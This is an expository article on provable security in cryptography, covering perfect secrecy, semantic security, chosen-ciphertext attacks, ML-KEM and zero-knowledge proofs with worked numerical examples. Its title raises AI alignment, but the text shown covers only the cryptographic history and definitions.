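# Provable security and differential privacy: defining secrecy and privacy against every adversary, and whether AI alignment could be defined the same way

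## What does it mean to define security against every adversary?

Provable security is a method in cryptography, the study of schemes that must achieve some goal despite an opponent. A cryptographer first defines mathematically what a scheme must achieve and against what kind of attacker, then builds a scheme and proves that it meets the definition, nearly always by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali started the method in 1982 with a definition of secrecy for encryption now called semantic security. Later researchers applied it to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, and to differential privacy, which limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. The method's success in these areas raises the question of whether anyone could define good behaviour in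 an AI system the same way.

All of these definitions involve an adversary. The adversary can be any algorithm that tries to break the scheme within stated limits on computing power and access, so a guarantee against every adversary has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For most of the history of cryptography, no practical cipher had such a guarantee.

### Schemes and attacks

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) describes cryptography before 1982 as consisting of schemes and attacks. Someone proposed a cipher, others tried to break it, and the only reason to trust it was that clever people had tried and failed. Rogaway concedes in a footnote that this greatly simplifies the history, but it is broadly accurate.

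Confidence of that sort has often been wrong. The Vigenère cipher, which Barak's textbook chapter *Cryptography* describes, shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. This evens out the letter frequencies that analysts use to break simpler ciphers, and people thought it unbreakable for about three hundred years. Charles Babbage broke it in 1854, and Friedrich Kasiski published a break in 1863. Once an analyst guesses the length of the keyword, the cipher can be split into several simple ones, each of which can be broken by counting letter frequencies. Confederate generals still used it in the American Civil War, and Union officers routinely read their messages. Even after the Second World War, some German generals refused to believe that the Allies had broken the Enigma machine.

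Cipher designers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries sometimes offered a mathematical argument for security by counting the possible keys, according to Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Analysts broke those ciphers so often that mathematical proof fell into disrepute, and attack by experts became the accepted test. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, shows why counting keys is not enough. It has 26! keys, more than 10²⁶. Claude Shannon estimated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years to find the right one. Yet a person with a table of letter frequencies can solve the cipher by hand, and about thirty letters of English ciphertext are normally enough to determine the message. The number of keys measures only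 how much work an exhaustive search takes, not how hard other attacks are.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon also gave the first satisfactory definition of secrecy. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key, and that before intercepting anything the enemy can assign each possible message M a probability P(M). A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting a ciphertext never changes these probabilities, meaning that the probability of M given E equals P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E.

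His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Under key A, the sender transmits 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Key B reverses this. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 learns nothing about the message, because "no" under A and "yes" under B are equally likely to produce it. The one-time pad does the same for messages of any length. The sender adds a fresh random key bit to each message bit, modulo 2. Every possible n-bit ciphertext then appears with probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message was, so no amount of computing power helps an eavesdropper.

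Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Under any one key, different messages must produce different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Perfect secrecy also requires that any given message could have produced any of these ciphertexts, and each one would take a different key. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages, so hiding a million arbitrary bits takes at least a million bits of key. The Soviet Union relied on one-time pads, but making so much key material was such a burden that it began to use the same keys twice. American analysts noticed in 1943, and as Barak recounts, the resulting Venona project exposed hundreds of agents.

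For ciphers with short keys, Shannon could only describe what would be desirable. He wrote that the designer must be sure that "no method whatever will break the system easily", not just that the standard methods of attack fail. Many ciphers built to resist every known attack had fallen to new ones. He suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. This was an early form of the modern approach, but Shannon found the ideas too difficult to define precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

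### The parts of a definition

A modern definition of security specifies what type of object the scheme is, what the adversary may do, what counts as winning, and how to measure success.

Diffie and Hellman had already ranked attacks on encryption by what the adversary can do. In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst has only intercepted ciphertexts. In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has some messages and their encryptions, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst can choose messages and see how they encrypt. A firm comes close to a chosen-plaintext attack when it submits a proposal to a competitor, expecting the competitor to encrypt it and send it to headquarters. Cryptographers tend to assume more access than real attackers get. The usual definition of security for block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, lets the adversary request the encryption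 of any blocks it likes. Rogaway defends this pessimistic definition on the grounds that AES appears to meet it and designers can build on it with simple proofs, whereas weaker, more realistic definitions have not proved useful for designing anything.

Rogaway's worked example is the pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The definition goes back to Manuel Blum, Micali and Andrew Yao, who worked at nearly the same time as Goldwasser and Micali. As a type of object, a generator G is any function from n-bit strings to N-bit strings, with N larger than n. The output doesn't have to look random, so a function that ignores its 100-bit seed and returns 200 zeros is a pseudorandom generator in this sense. Rogaway insists on keeping the type separate from the measure of quality, because nobody can judge how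 well an object does its job before knowing what the object is.

Quality comes in through a security game, a precisely described interaction with a stated condition for winning. The adversary here is a distinguisher D, an algorithm that can request strings and must finally output 0 or 1. In game 1, every request returns G(s) for a fresh random seed s. In game 0, every request returns a truly random N-bit string. D should output 1 when it is in game 1 and 0 when it is in game 0, and its advantage is

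Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

An algorithm that ignores its input and tosses a coin has an advantage of ½ − ½ = 0. An advantage of 0.9 means the generator is failing badly, while 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, means D does almost no better than tossing a coin.

The generator that returns 200 zeros fails this definition. Suppose D requests one string and outputs 1 if every bit is zero, and 0 otherwise. In game 1 the string is always all zeros, so D outputs 1 with probability 1. In game 0 the string is random, so D outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. D's advantage, which measures how badly the generator fails, is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, or almost 1, after a single request.

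Suppose the designer replaces the zeros with a fixed string of 200 bits generated by fair coin tosses. The string will very probably have about as many ones as zeros and no visible pattern, and standard statistical tests would likely find nothing wrong with it. The designer could then truthfully report that every known attack fails. But the generator is exactly as bad as before, because there is a distinguisher with that string written into its code, and its advantage is again 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰. It doesn't matter whether anyone has written this distinguisher yet, because the definition covers all algorithms of the permitted kind, not just known attacks.

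### How much computing, and how small an advantage

The definition can't cover literally every algorithm, because no generator could meet it. D can always request one string and compare it with the generator's output for every possible seed. With 100-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, this attack has an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about forty trillion years at a billion trials a second. A usable definition therefore requires that every efficient adversary have a small advantage, and cryptographers define "efficient" and "small" in two ways.

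Asymptotic security treats the scheme as a family with an adjustable size n, such as the seed length. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ for every constant c; for example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. These definitions, which the early theory used throughout, classify a scheme as either secure or not, but an engineer can't determine from them alone whether 128-bit keys are long enough.

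Concrete security, which Mihir Bellare and Rogaway popularized, leaves "efficient" and "small" undefined. A theorem bounds the advantage of any adversary that runs for a given number of steps and makes a given number of requests, and the user decides what is acceptable. Rogaway thinks the core idea of a definition stays the same whether it is stated concretely or asymptotically. He also thinks the habit of stating definitions asymptotically widened the gap between theorists and practitioners, who found the language and the inefficient schemes of little use.

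A recent result shows how far asymptotic and concrete security can diverge. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a quantum attack, found by one of its models, on problems about module lattices, which are highly structured grids of points in many dimensions. Two encryption and signature standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rest on such lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explained that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Enlarging the keys would therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. At the key sizes in use, however, the group estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even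 at the lowest security levels, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. That is vastly more than older attacks need, and even those are infeasible. The attack thus seriously weakens the standards' asymptotic security but, for now, leaves their concrete security unchanged. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but whether they will make it work at practical key sizes is an open question.

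### Hardness assumptions and reductions

If a cipher only has to resist adversaries limited to feasible computation, its key can be shorter than its messages, but its security then rests on unproved assumptions. Barak proves that if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then an efficient algorithm breaks every cipher whose messages are longer than its key. This is because finding a key that turns a given message into a given ciphertext is such a problem, since anyone given the key can quickly check it. An unconditional proof that a short-key cipher is secure would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead start from a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a given mathematical problem has no efficient solution. One such assumption is that a generator's output is indistinguishable from random.

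A reduction connects the assumption to the scheme. It proves that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem, so by contraposition, if the problem is hard, the scheme is secure. Barak's example is the one-time pad with a stretched key. The sender stretches a short key k into G(k) and sends x ⊕ G(k), where x is the message and ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition modulo 2. The sender uses each key for only one message.

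Suppose an efficient adversary A can tell encryptions of some message x from encryptions of another message x′. Say it outputs 1 with probability p on encryptions of x and p′ on encryptions of x′, with p − p′ = δ. Let u be the probability that A outputs 1 on a truly random string. Since

δ = (p − u) + (u − p′),

at least one of the brackets is δ/2 or more. Take the case where it is p − u. Build a distinguisher D against the generator as follows: on receiving a string Y, compute Y ⊕ x, run A on the result, and output whatever A outputs. If Y came from the generator, A has received a genuine encryption of x, and D outputs 1 with probability p. If Y was random, then Y ⊕ x is random as well, and D outputs 1 with probability u. So D has advantage at least δ/2 against G, and it takes hardly longer to run than A. In the remaining case the same construction works with x′ in place of x and the output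 flipped.

For example, if no distinguisher with a given running time has advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰ against the generator, then no adversary with about the same running time has advantage above 2⁻³⁹ against the cipher. The proof assumes nothing about how the adversary A works except that it is efficient, so it applies to any efficient algorithm, including frequency counting and methods that nobody has invented yet.

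The evidence for the assumption is still that people have tried for years to break it and failed, and assumptions supported this way sometimes turn out to be false. An example from outside cryptography is the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n². Computer scientists assumed that no method could improve on this by a polynomial factor, and they used reductions to conclude that many geometric problems were equally hard. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, whose running time grows as n to the power 1.9992. The reductions remain correct, as Fischer observes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026), but they are no longer evidence that the geometric problems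 are hard.

Deployed cryptography faces the same risk. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not beneath NIST's newer standards. The companies describe repeated attempts to break a system as the way people come to trust it. Cryptographers believed this before 1982 too, but a reduction lets analysts concentrate those attempts on a few plainly stated problems instead of starting afresh with every new cipher.

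### Definition, construction, proof

Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, lists three steps in the approach that emerged from work in 1982: defining the problem, devising a protocol for it, and proving by a reduction that the protocol meets the definition. Goldwasser and Micali took all three steps for encryption.

A security definition can be useful even when nobody has proved that a scheme meets it. The US National Security Agency once published Dual Counter Mode, an encryption scheme that was also supposed to detect tampering, and said it had taken a year and a half to develop. Rogaway, who says he is no skilled codebreaker, broke it within minutes while reading the specification. He credits the break to having a definition of what such a scheme must achieve, which the agency's designers evidently lacked.

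## How did semantic security settle what encryption must hide?

By 1980 cryptographers had several designs for public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman had proposed in 1976. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt them. The designs used trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert without some secret. In RSA, the best-known design, the public key is an exponent s and a number n, the product of two large secret primes. The sender turns a message m into mˢ mod n, the remainder when mˢ is divided by n. Nobody knew an efficient way to recover m without the two primes.

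A function can be hard to invert and still hide messages badly. Suppose a client will send a broker either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the broker's public key and see which result matches the client's ciphertext. She then knows the message without having inverted the function. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, compared trapdoor functions to a handkerchief over the face. It hides a person's identity from strangers but not from close family, and even strangers can see height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to invert on random numbers might be easy to invert on English sentences, or might give away every other bit of the message.

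Even a proof of security could leave this gap open. Michael Rabin had proposed a variant of RSA with s = 2 and proved that decrypting it is as hard as factoring n. Suppose a device can find square roots modulo 77. Someone picks 10 and gives the device its square, 100, which is 23 modulo 77. The square roots of 23 are 10, −10, 45 and −45, and the device cannot determine which one was picked. If it returns 45, then 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77, which gives the factorization. But this works only if the device can handle the squares of random numbers. A device that decrypted only English sentences would return nothing for the square of a random number, and for the square of a sentence it would return the same sentence, which doesn't help with factoring. So Rabin's theorem did not rule out an attacker who could decrypt everyone's English messages.

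### Marked cards

A problem about poker led Goldwasser and Micali to a definition. Robert Floyd had asked whether two people could play a fair game over the telephone. In *Mental Poker* (1979), Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proved that this is impossible for players with unlimited computing power, then gave a protocol for players with limited power. Alice encrypts all 52 cards with her key, shuffles them and sends them to Bob. Bob picks five at random and returns them, and Alice decrypts them to get her hand. Bob picks five more, encrypts them again with his own key and sends them to Alice. The two encryptions can be removed in either order, so Alice removes hers and sends the cards back for Bob to decrypt.

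The cipher they suggested turns a card x into xᵏ mod n, where n is a large prime and k is a secret odd number. Richard Lipton soon noticed that it leaked information about the cards. A number is a quadratic residue modulo n if it is the remainder when some square is divided by n. Modulo 11, for example, the residues are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Raising a number to an odd power never changes whether it is a residue. With k = 3, the residue 3 becomes 5, another residue, and the non-residue 2 becomes 8, another non-residue. Because n is prime, it is easy to check whether a number is a residue, so Bob can sort the encrypted deck into residues and non-residues and compare it with the original cards. This gives him about one bit of information per card.

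An obvious fix is to represent every card by a residue. According to Fortune and Merritt's *Poker Protocols* (1985), Lipton discussed this but pointed out that it would still give no guarantee, and other bits seemed likely to leak. In her historical lecture *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser recalls that this left her and Micali asking what partial information is and what it would mean to prove that a cipher hides it.

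### Two definitions

Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 answer covered only yes-or-no properties of the message that are easy to compute, and their proof assumed that all messages are equally likely. Their 1984 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption*, removed both restrictions. The result is semantic security, which means that a ciphertext helps no efficient adversary compute anything about the message.

Some facts are easy to guess without any ciphertext. If a general orders a retreat nine days out of ten, anyone who always guesses "retreat" is right 90 percent of the time, and no cipher can prevent that. The definition therefore compares an adversary who has the ciphertext with one who doesn't. In the modern form given by Reyzin, in *Encryption*, f(m) is whatever the adversary wants to know about a message m, h(m) is what it already knows, and |m| is the length of the message. A scheme is semantically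 secure if for every efficient algorithm A there is an efficient algorithm B such that

Pr[A(public key, ciphertext, h(m), |m|) = f(m)] − Pr[B(h(m), |m|) = f(m)]

is negligible, whatever f and h are and however the sender chooses messages. In the general's case, the ciphertext must not raise the 90 percent by more than a negligible amount. B receives the length because encryption does not hide it. Everything else about the message is covered, including functions f that no computer could evaluate.

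Semantic security is Shannon's perfect secrecy restricted to efficient adversaries. Public-key encryption needs this restriction because the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message. An adversary with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message with every possible random choice until one result matched the ciphertext.

The same 1984 paper also defines security by a game. The adversary sees the public key and chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. It receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess. Its advantage is

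Pr[it outputs 1 given an encryption of m₁] − Pr[it outputs 1 given an encryption of m₀],

and the scheme has indistinguishability if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible. The game says nothing about meaning or partial information, but a scheme that meets either definition also meets the other. Proofs usually use the game because it is easier to work with.

No deterministic public-key scheme meets either definition. In the game, the adversary encrypts m₀ and m₁ with the public key, checks which result matches the ciphertext it was given, and wins with advantage 1. The scheme also fails semantic security, because if the message is equally likely to be "buy" or "sell", an adversary with the ciphertext can always identify it by the same method, while one without it is right half the time. Encryption therefore has to be random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts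 and an eavesdropper who encrypts a guess almost never gets the ciphertext that was sent. Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, says in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* that many people found this surprising. Adding random bits to a message before applying a trapdoor function isn't enough, since the function might still reveal bits of the message.

### Encrypting a single bit

To build a scheme that met the definition, Goldwasser and Micali needed a yes-or-no question that only someone with a secret could answer, but for which anyone could produce random examples of both answers. A random "yes" example could then encrypt 0, and a random "no" example 1. They chose the property behind Lipton's leak, but with a product of two primes instead of a single prime.

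Raising a number to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo a prime p gives 1 if the number is a residue and −1 if it isn't. A number is a residue modulo a product N of two primes only if it is a residue modulo both. Anyone who knows the primes can check this easily, but mathematicians knew no efficient way to check it without them, although Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801. Anyone can partly test a number without the primes by computing its Jacobi symbol, which is +1 if the number is a residue modulo both primes or neither, and −1 if it is a residue modulo exactly one. The scheme therefore uses only numbers whose symbol is +1, half of which are residues.

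In a small example, the public key is N = 77, which is 7 × 11, and y = 6. The residues are 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 modulo 11, so 6 is a non-residue modulo both primes. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with 77 and sends r² mod 77. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends 6r² mod 77. With r = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. With r = 2, they become 4 and 24. Each bit has fifteen possible ciphertexts. Publishing y = 3 would make the scheme insecure, because 3 is a residue modulo 11 but not modulo 7. Every encryption of 1 would then have the Jacobi symbol −1, and anyone could read the message.

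The receiver decrypts by working modulo 7. The ciphertext 23 leaves remainder 2, and 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1, so 23 is a residue and the bit is 0. The ciphertext 61 leaves remainder 5, and 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 6, which is −1 modulo 7, so the bit is 1. Checking one prime is enough because a number with symbol +1 is a residue modulo both primes or neither. A real key would use primes hundreds of digits long, because 77 is easy to factor.

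### Why a slightly better guess would solve the whole problem

Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with 51 percent accuracy. It can then recognize random residues slightly better than chance. The problem could still be hard, because the adversary might be right only on some easy numbers. Goldwasser recalls that when she asked the mathematician Lehmer how he would guess, he said he was not a gambling man and wouldn't guess unless the number was small.

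Goldwasser and Micali proved that, for a given N, either all the numbers are easy or hardly any are. Take any number q with symbol +1 and multiply it by a fresh random square. If q is a residue, the product is a random residue, and if q is a non-residue, the product is a random non-residue. Multiplying 61 by 2², for instance, gives 13 modulo 77, another non-residue. This allows anyone to use the adversary to test q:

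1. Give the adversary many random squares and count how often it answers "residue".
2. Multiply q by many random squares, give the adversary the products, and count again.
3. Conclude that q is a residue if the two rates are close.

An adversary that is right 51 percent of the time answers "residue" two percentage points more often on residues than on non-residues. With a million trials for each count, this difference is enough to classify q correctly with probability at least 98 percent. More trials make the probability of error as small as desired. So an adversary with even a small advantage against one-bit messages could be used to decide efficiently whether any number with symbol +1 is a residue modulo N.

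Publishing y does not help the attacker, because someone who lacked a non-residue could draw candidates at random, half of which would be suitable, and test which ones made the adversary work. But the argument keeps N fixed, and Goldwasser listed as an open problem whether a method that works for one N could be made to work for any other. The scheme therefore has to assume that the problem is hard for randomly chosen N, not just for the worst ones.

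For longer messages, the sender encrypts each bit separately, with a new r each time. Suppose an adversary distinguishes encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111 with advantage 0.3. Changing one bit at a time gives the sequence 000, 100, 110, 111. The changes in the adversary's behaviour over the three steps add up to 0.3, so at least one step must account for 0.1 or more, and running the adversary on sample encryptions shows which. Say it is the step from 100 to 110. We can then test whether a number is a residue by placing it between an encryption of 1 and an encryption of 0 and running the adversary on the result. This distinguishes encryptions of a single bit with advantage at least 0.1, which the previous argument rules out. For a message of ℓ bits, an advantage of δ becomes at least δ/ℓ on a single bit. This makes no difference to asymptotic security, but it weakens the concrete bound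 by a factor of ℓ.

The ciphertexts are long because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as N. With a 2048-bit N, a 256-bit message takes up 64 kilobytes. Blum and Goldwasser (1984), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, soon offered a scheme with shorter ciphertexts. In practice, as Reyzin explains, senders use public-key encryption only for a short key and encrypt the message itself with a much faster cipher under that key.

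Goldwasser and Micali also used their scheme to build a poker protocol, for two players only, that provably hides every bit of information about a card if the underlying number problems are hard.

### Attackers who can ask for decryptions

The adversary in these definitions only listens. The 1984 paper acknowledges other attacks and cites 1982 work in which Goldwasser, Micali and Tong considered a chosen-ciphertext attack, where the adversary can submit ciphertexts of its own and learn how they decrypt.

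The quadratic residuosity scheme does not protect against this. An adversary who intercepts 61 can multiply it by 4 to get 13, a different ciphertext for the same bit. If the adversary can get the receiver to decrypt 13, it learns that the original bit was 1. The adversary can also change messages without reading them, since multiplying a ciphertext by y = 6 flips the bit, as when 23 becomes 61. A bidder at an auction could alter a rival's sealed bid this way. Cryptographers call such ciphertexts malleable.

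In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung formally defined security against chosen-ciphertext attack. Their adversary can request decryptions until it receives the ciphertext it has to identify. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after that, of any ciphertext except the one it has to identify. The rest of the game is unchanged. This stronger property is now called IND-CCA. The original property, where the adversary gets no decryptions, is called IND-CPA, for chosen-plaintext attack, which anyone with the public key can carry out.

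One could reasonably doubt that real systems needed this, since no sensible receiver decrypts messages for an enemy. In practice, RSA encryption commonly followed the PKCS #1 standard. Version 1.5, from November 1993, put a zero byte, a byte of value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes and another zero byte in front of the message, then applied RSA to the whole block. The random bytes kept an attacker from checking a guess at the message simply by encrypting it and comparing the results. Reyzin says that at some point people believed the scheme was secure even against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but nobody had proved it.

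In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt an RSA ciphertext by using a server that revealed only whether decrypted blocks were correctly formatted. Some servers returned an error when a block did not begin with the right two bytes. Multiplying a ciphertext by tᵉ mod n, where e and n are the public exponent and modulus, multiplies the hidden block by t modulo n. Each time the server accepted such an altered ciphertext, the attacker learned that t times the block, modulo n, lay within a narrow range, which ruled out most of the remaining possibilities for the block. On the order of a million queries recovered the whole message, which in web traffic was the material for the session's keys.

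Theorists had therefore identified the danger before the standard came out, and had defined a security property that would have ruled it out. The scheme was deployed anyway, though a revision was already under way when the attack appeared. The later versions, 2.0 and 2.1, have proofs of chosen-ciphertext security that treat a hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function whose outputs are truly random. Cryptographers disagree about how much assurance such proofs give.

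### What the current standard has to achieve

A large quantum computer could factor N, which would break both RSA and the quadratic residuosity scheme. The definitions don't depend on factoring, so designers could keep them and look for a different hard problem. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (FIPS 203, 2024) specifies a replacement scheme, ML-KEM, whose security relies on the assumption that certain systems of noisy linear equations over module lattices are hard to solve, even with a quantum computer.

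ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which produces a random shared key and a ciphertext from which the receiver can compute the same key. It is designed to meet IND-CCA, adapted to keys. The adversary receives a ciphertext with either the real key or an unrelated random string, and must tell which it has. It may request the keys for any other ciphertexts. A weaker IND-CPA mechanism can suffice when each key pair is used only once, but an attacker can send many ciphertexts to a server that reuses its key pair.

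The designers reached this target in two steps. According to a 2023 draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, Kyber, the scheme from which NIST derived ML-KEM, starts with an encryption scheme that is only IND-CPA secure and has malleable ciphertexts. The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform then makes it secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. The sender computes the randomness for encryption by hashing a random message and the public key. The receiver decrypts, repeats the encryption and compares the result with the ciphertext that arrived. If someone has altered it, the two won't match, and the receiver's software produces a random-looking key instead of an error message, which removes the signal that Bleichenbacher used. At the middle security level, a ciphertext that conveys a 256-bit key is 1,088 bytes long, compared with 64 kilobytes in the earlier example of encrypting bit by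 bit.

*Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to using such schemes, sets three conditions for security. A scheme must meet the definition, but it must also be implemented and deployed securely. Secure implementation includes protection against leaks through physical behaviour such as timing.

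## How can a proof convince without revealing anything, and how did it reach everyday use?

Encryption protects people who trust each other from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't help when the secret must be kept from the recipient of the message. A poker player may want to show her opponent that she encrypted the deck correctly without showing him the cards. A customer may want to show a shop that he is over 18 without giving his date of birth.

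An ordinary proof reveals more than the fact that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of a network in which some route visits every point exactly once and ends where it began. Showing the route proves that it exists, but the listener then knows the route and can prove the claim to other people. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff, who first presented the paper in 1985, wanted a proof that revealed only that the statement was true. They had in mind protocols that would be secure if an angel could vouch for some fact at the right moment, and wanted a proof that could replace the angel.

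Some earlier protocols seemed to convince without revealing anything. In Manuel Blum's method for tossing a coin over the telephone, one player had to convince the other that a number had prime factors of a certain kind without revealing them. The protocol didn't obviously give the factors away, but it was unclear how much it revealed about them. Once Goldwasser and colleagues had defined what it means to reveal nothing, they could say that a slightly modified version provably met the definition.

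### Proof by questioning

An interactive proof differs from a written one in two ways. The person checking it, the verifier, asks the prover questions and tosses coins to choose them, so the prover can't prepare the answers. The verifier also accepts a tiny chance of error. The verifier has to be efficient, but the definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. It requires two properties:

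- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier rejects, except with negligible probability, whatever the prover does.

One of the first examples uses quadratic residues, the numbers behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme. Suppose the statement is that 23 is a residue modulo 77, meaning that some number squared leaves remainder 23. The prover knows such a number, 10, and wants to keep it secret. In real use the modulus would be too large for the verifier to factor, so it could not check the claim alone. Each round has three steps:

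1. The prover picks a random number r and sends u = r² mod 77.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a square root of either u or 23u.
3. The prover answers r in the first case and 10r mod 77 in the second. The verifier squares the answer to check it.

With r = 2, the prover sends u = 4. If the verifier asks for a root of u, the answer is 2. If it asks for a root of 23u, the answer is 20, because 20² = 400 and 23 × 4 = 92 both leave remainder 15 when divided by 77.

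If the prover is lying, the number in question is not a residue. A residue multiplied by a non-residue is always a non-residue, so u and its product with that number can't both have square roots. The prover can therefore answer at most one of the two questions, and fails each round with probability at least ½. It passes twenty rounds with probability at most about one in a million.

Neither answer alone seems to help the verifier find 10. The number r is random, and 10r is equally random because multiplying by r hides the 10. Both answers together would reveal the secret, since 20 divided by 2 is 10, but the prover answers only one question for each u.

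### The simulator

That argument is persuasive but informal, and people once had persuasive informal arguments for the Vigenère cipher. The definition of zero-knowledge replaces it with a property that can be proved. The verifier's view is everything it sees during the conversation, including its own coin tosses. A simulator is an efficient algorithm that produces such views without access to the prover or the secret. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is a simulator whose output on any true statement cannot be distinguished from that verifier's real views by any efficient algorithm.

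A verifier that can compute something after talking to the prover can also compute it alone, by running the simulator and doing the same computation on the output. If this worked noticeably less often, the difference could be used to tell simulated views from real ones, which the definition rules out.

For the proof about 23, the simulator works backwards. It first guesses which question the verifier will ask. If it guesses that the verifier will ask for a root of 23u, it picks the answer, say 5, and solves for u. Since 5² = 25 and 23 × 58 also leaves remainder 25, it sets u = 58. It then gives 58 to the verifier's program. If the program asks for a root of 23u, the simulator answers 5 and keeps the round. Otherwise it rewinds the program to its state before the round and tries again with a new guess. Because u is a random residue whichever question the simulator guessed, it gives the program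 no information about the guess, and each round takes two attempts on average. The finished conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones, and the simulator never uses 10.

A dishonest prover can't do the same, because it has to send u before hearing the question and can't take it back, while the simulator can discard its failed attempts. The verifier is convinced because it chose the questions itself, but a recording of the conversation is worthless as evidence to anyone else, since the verifier could have made it up.

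The definition covers verifiers that cheat as well as those that follow the protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a proof that a number y is not a residue. The verifier sends a mixture of random squares and random squares multiplied by y, and the prover says which are which. If y were a residue, every number in the mixture would be a random residue and the prover could only guess. An honest verifier already knows the right answers, so it learns nothing from them. But a dishonest one could send 42 and find out whether 42 is a residue, which it may have been unable to compute. In a repaired version, the verifier must show that it constructed its questions properly before the prover answers them.

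The 1989 version of the definition also gives the verifier an extra input, which stands for anything it already knows, including past conversations. Without this input, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff could not prove that a zero-knowledge proof stays zero-knowledge when repeated. They had proved every intuitively obvious fact they tried to prove, but wrote that "only time will tell if these definitions are the right ones".

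### Three colours and locked boxes

The first zero-knowledge proofs covered only a few questions about numbers. In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* extended them to a very large class of statements, using a puzzle about colouring graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. The puzzle is to give each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for every large graph that can be coloured this way.

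Suppose the prover knows a colouring and wants to convince the verifier that one exists. They repeat the following round many times:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random. For example, every red point might become blue, every blue point green and every green point red. There are six possible shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing.
2. The prover puts the new colour of each point in a locked box marked with the point's number, and gives all the boxes to the verifier.
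3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
5. The verifier opens them and rejects the proof unless they contain two different colours.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one edge must be wrong however the prover fills the boxes. With 100 edges, the verifier picks a wrong edge with probability at least 1/100, so a cheating prover survives any one round with probability at most 0.99. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of surviving falls to at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds for a graph with m edges. For 100 edges this means 10,000 rounds, and the chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10⁴³.

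In each round the verifier sees only two different colours, in random order. The prover has to reshuffle the colours every round, because otherwise the verifier could open one edge after another and piece the colouring together.

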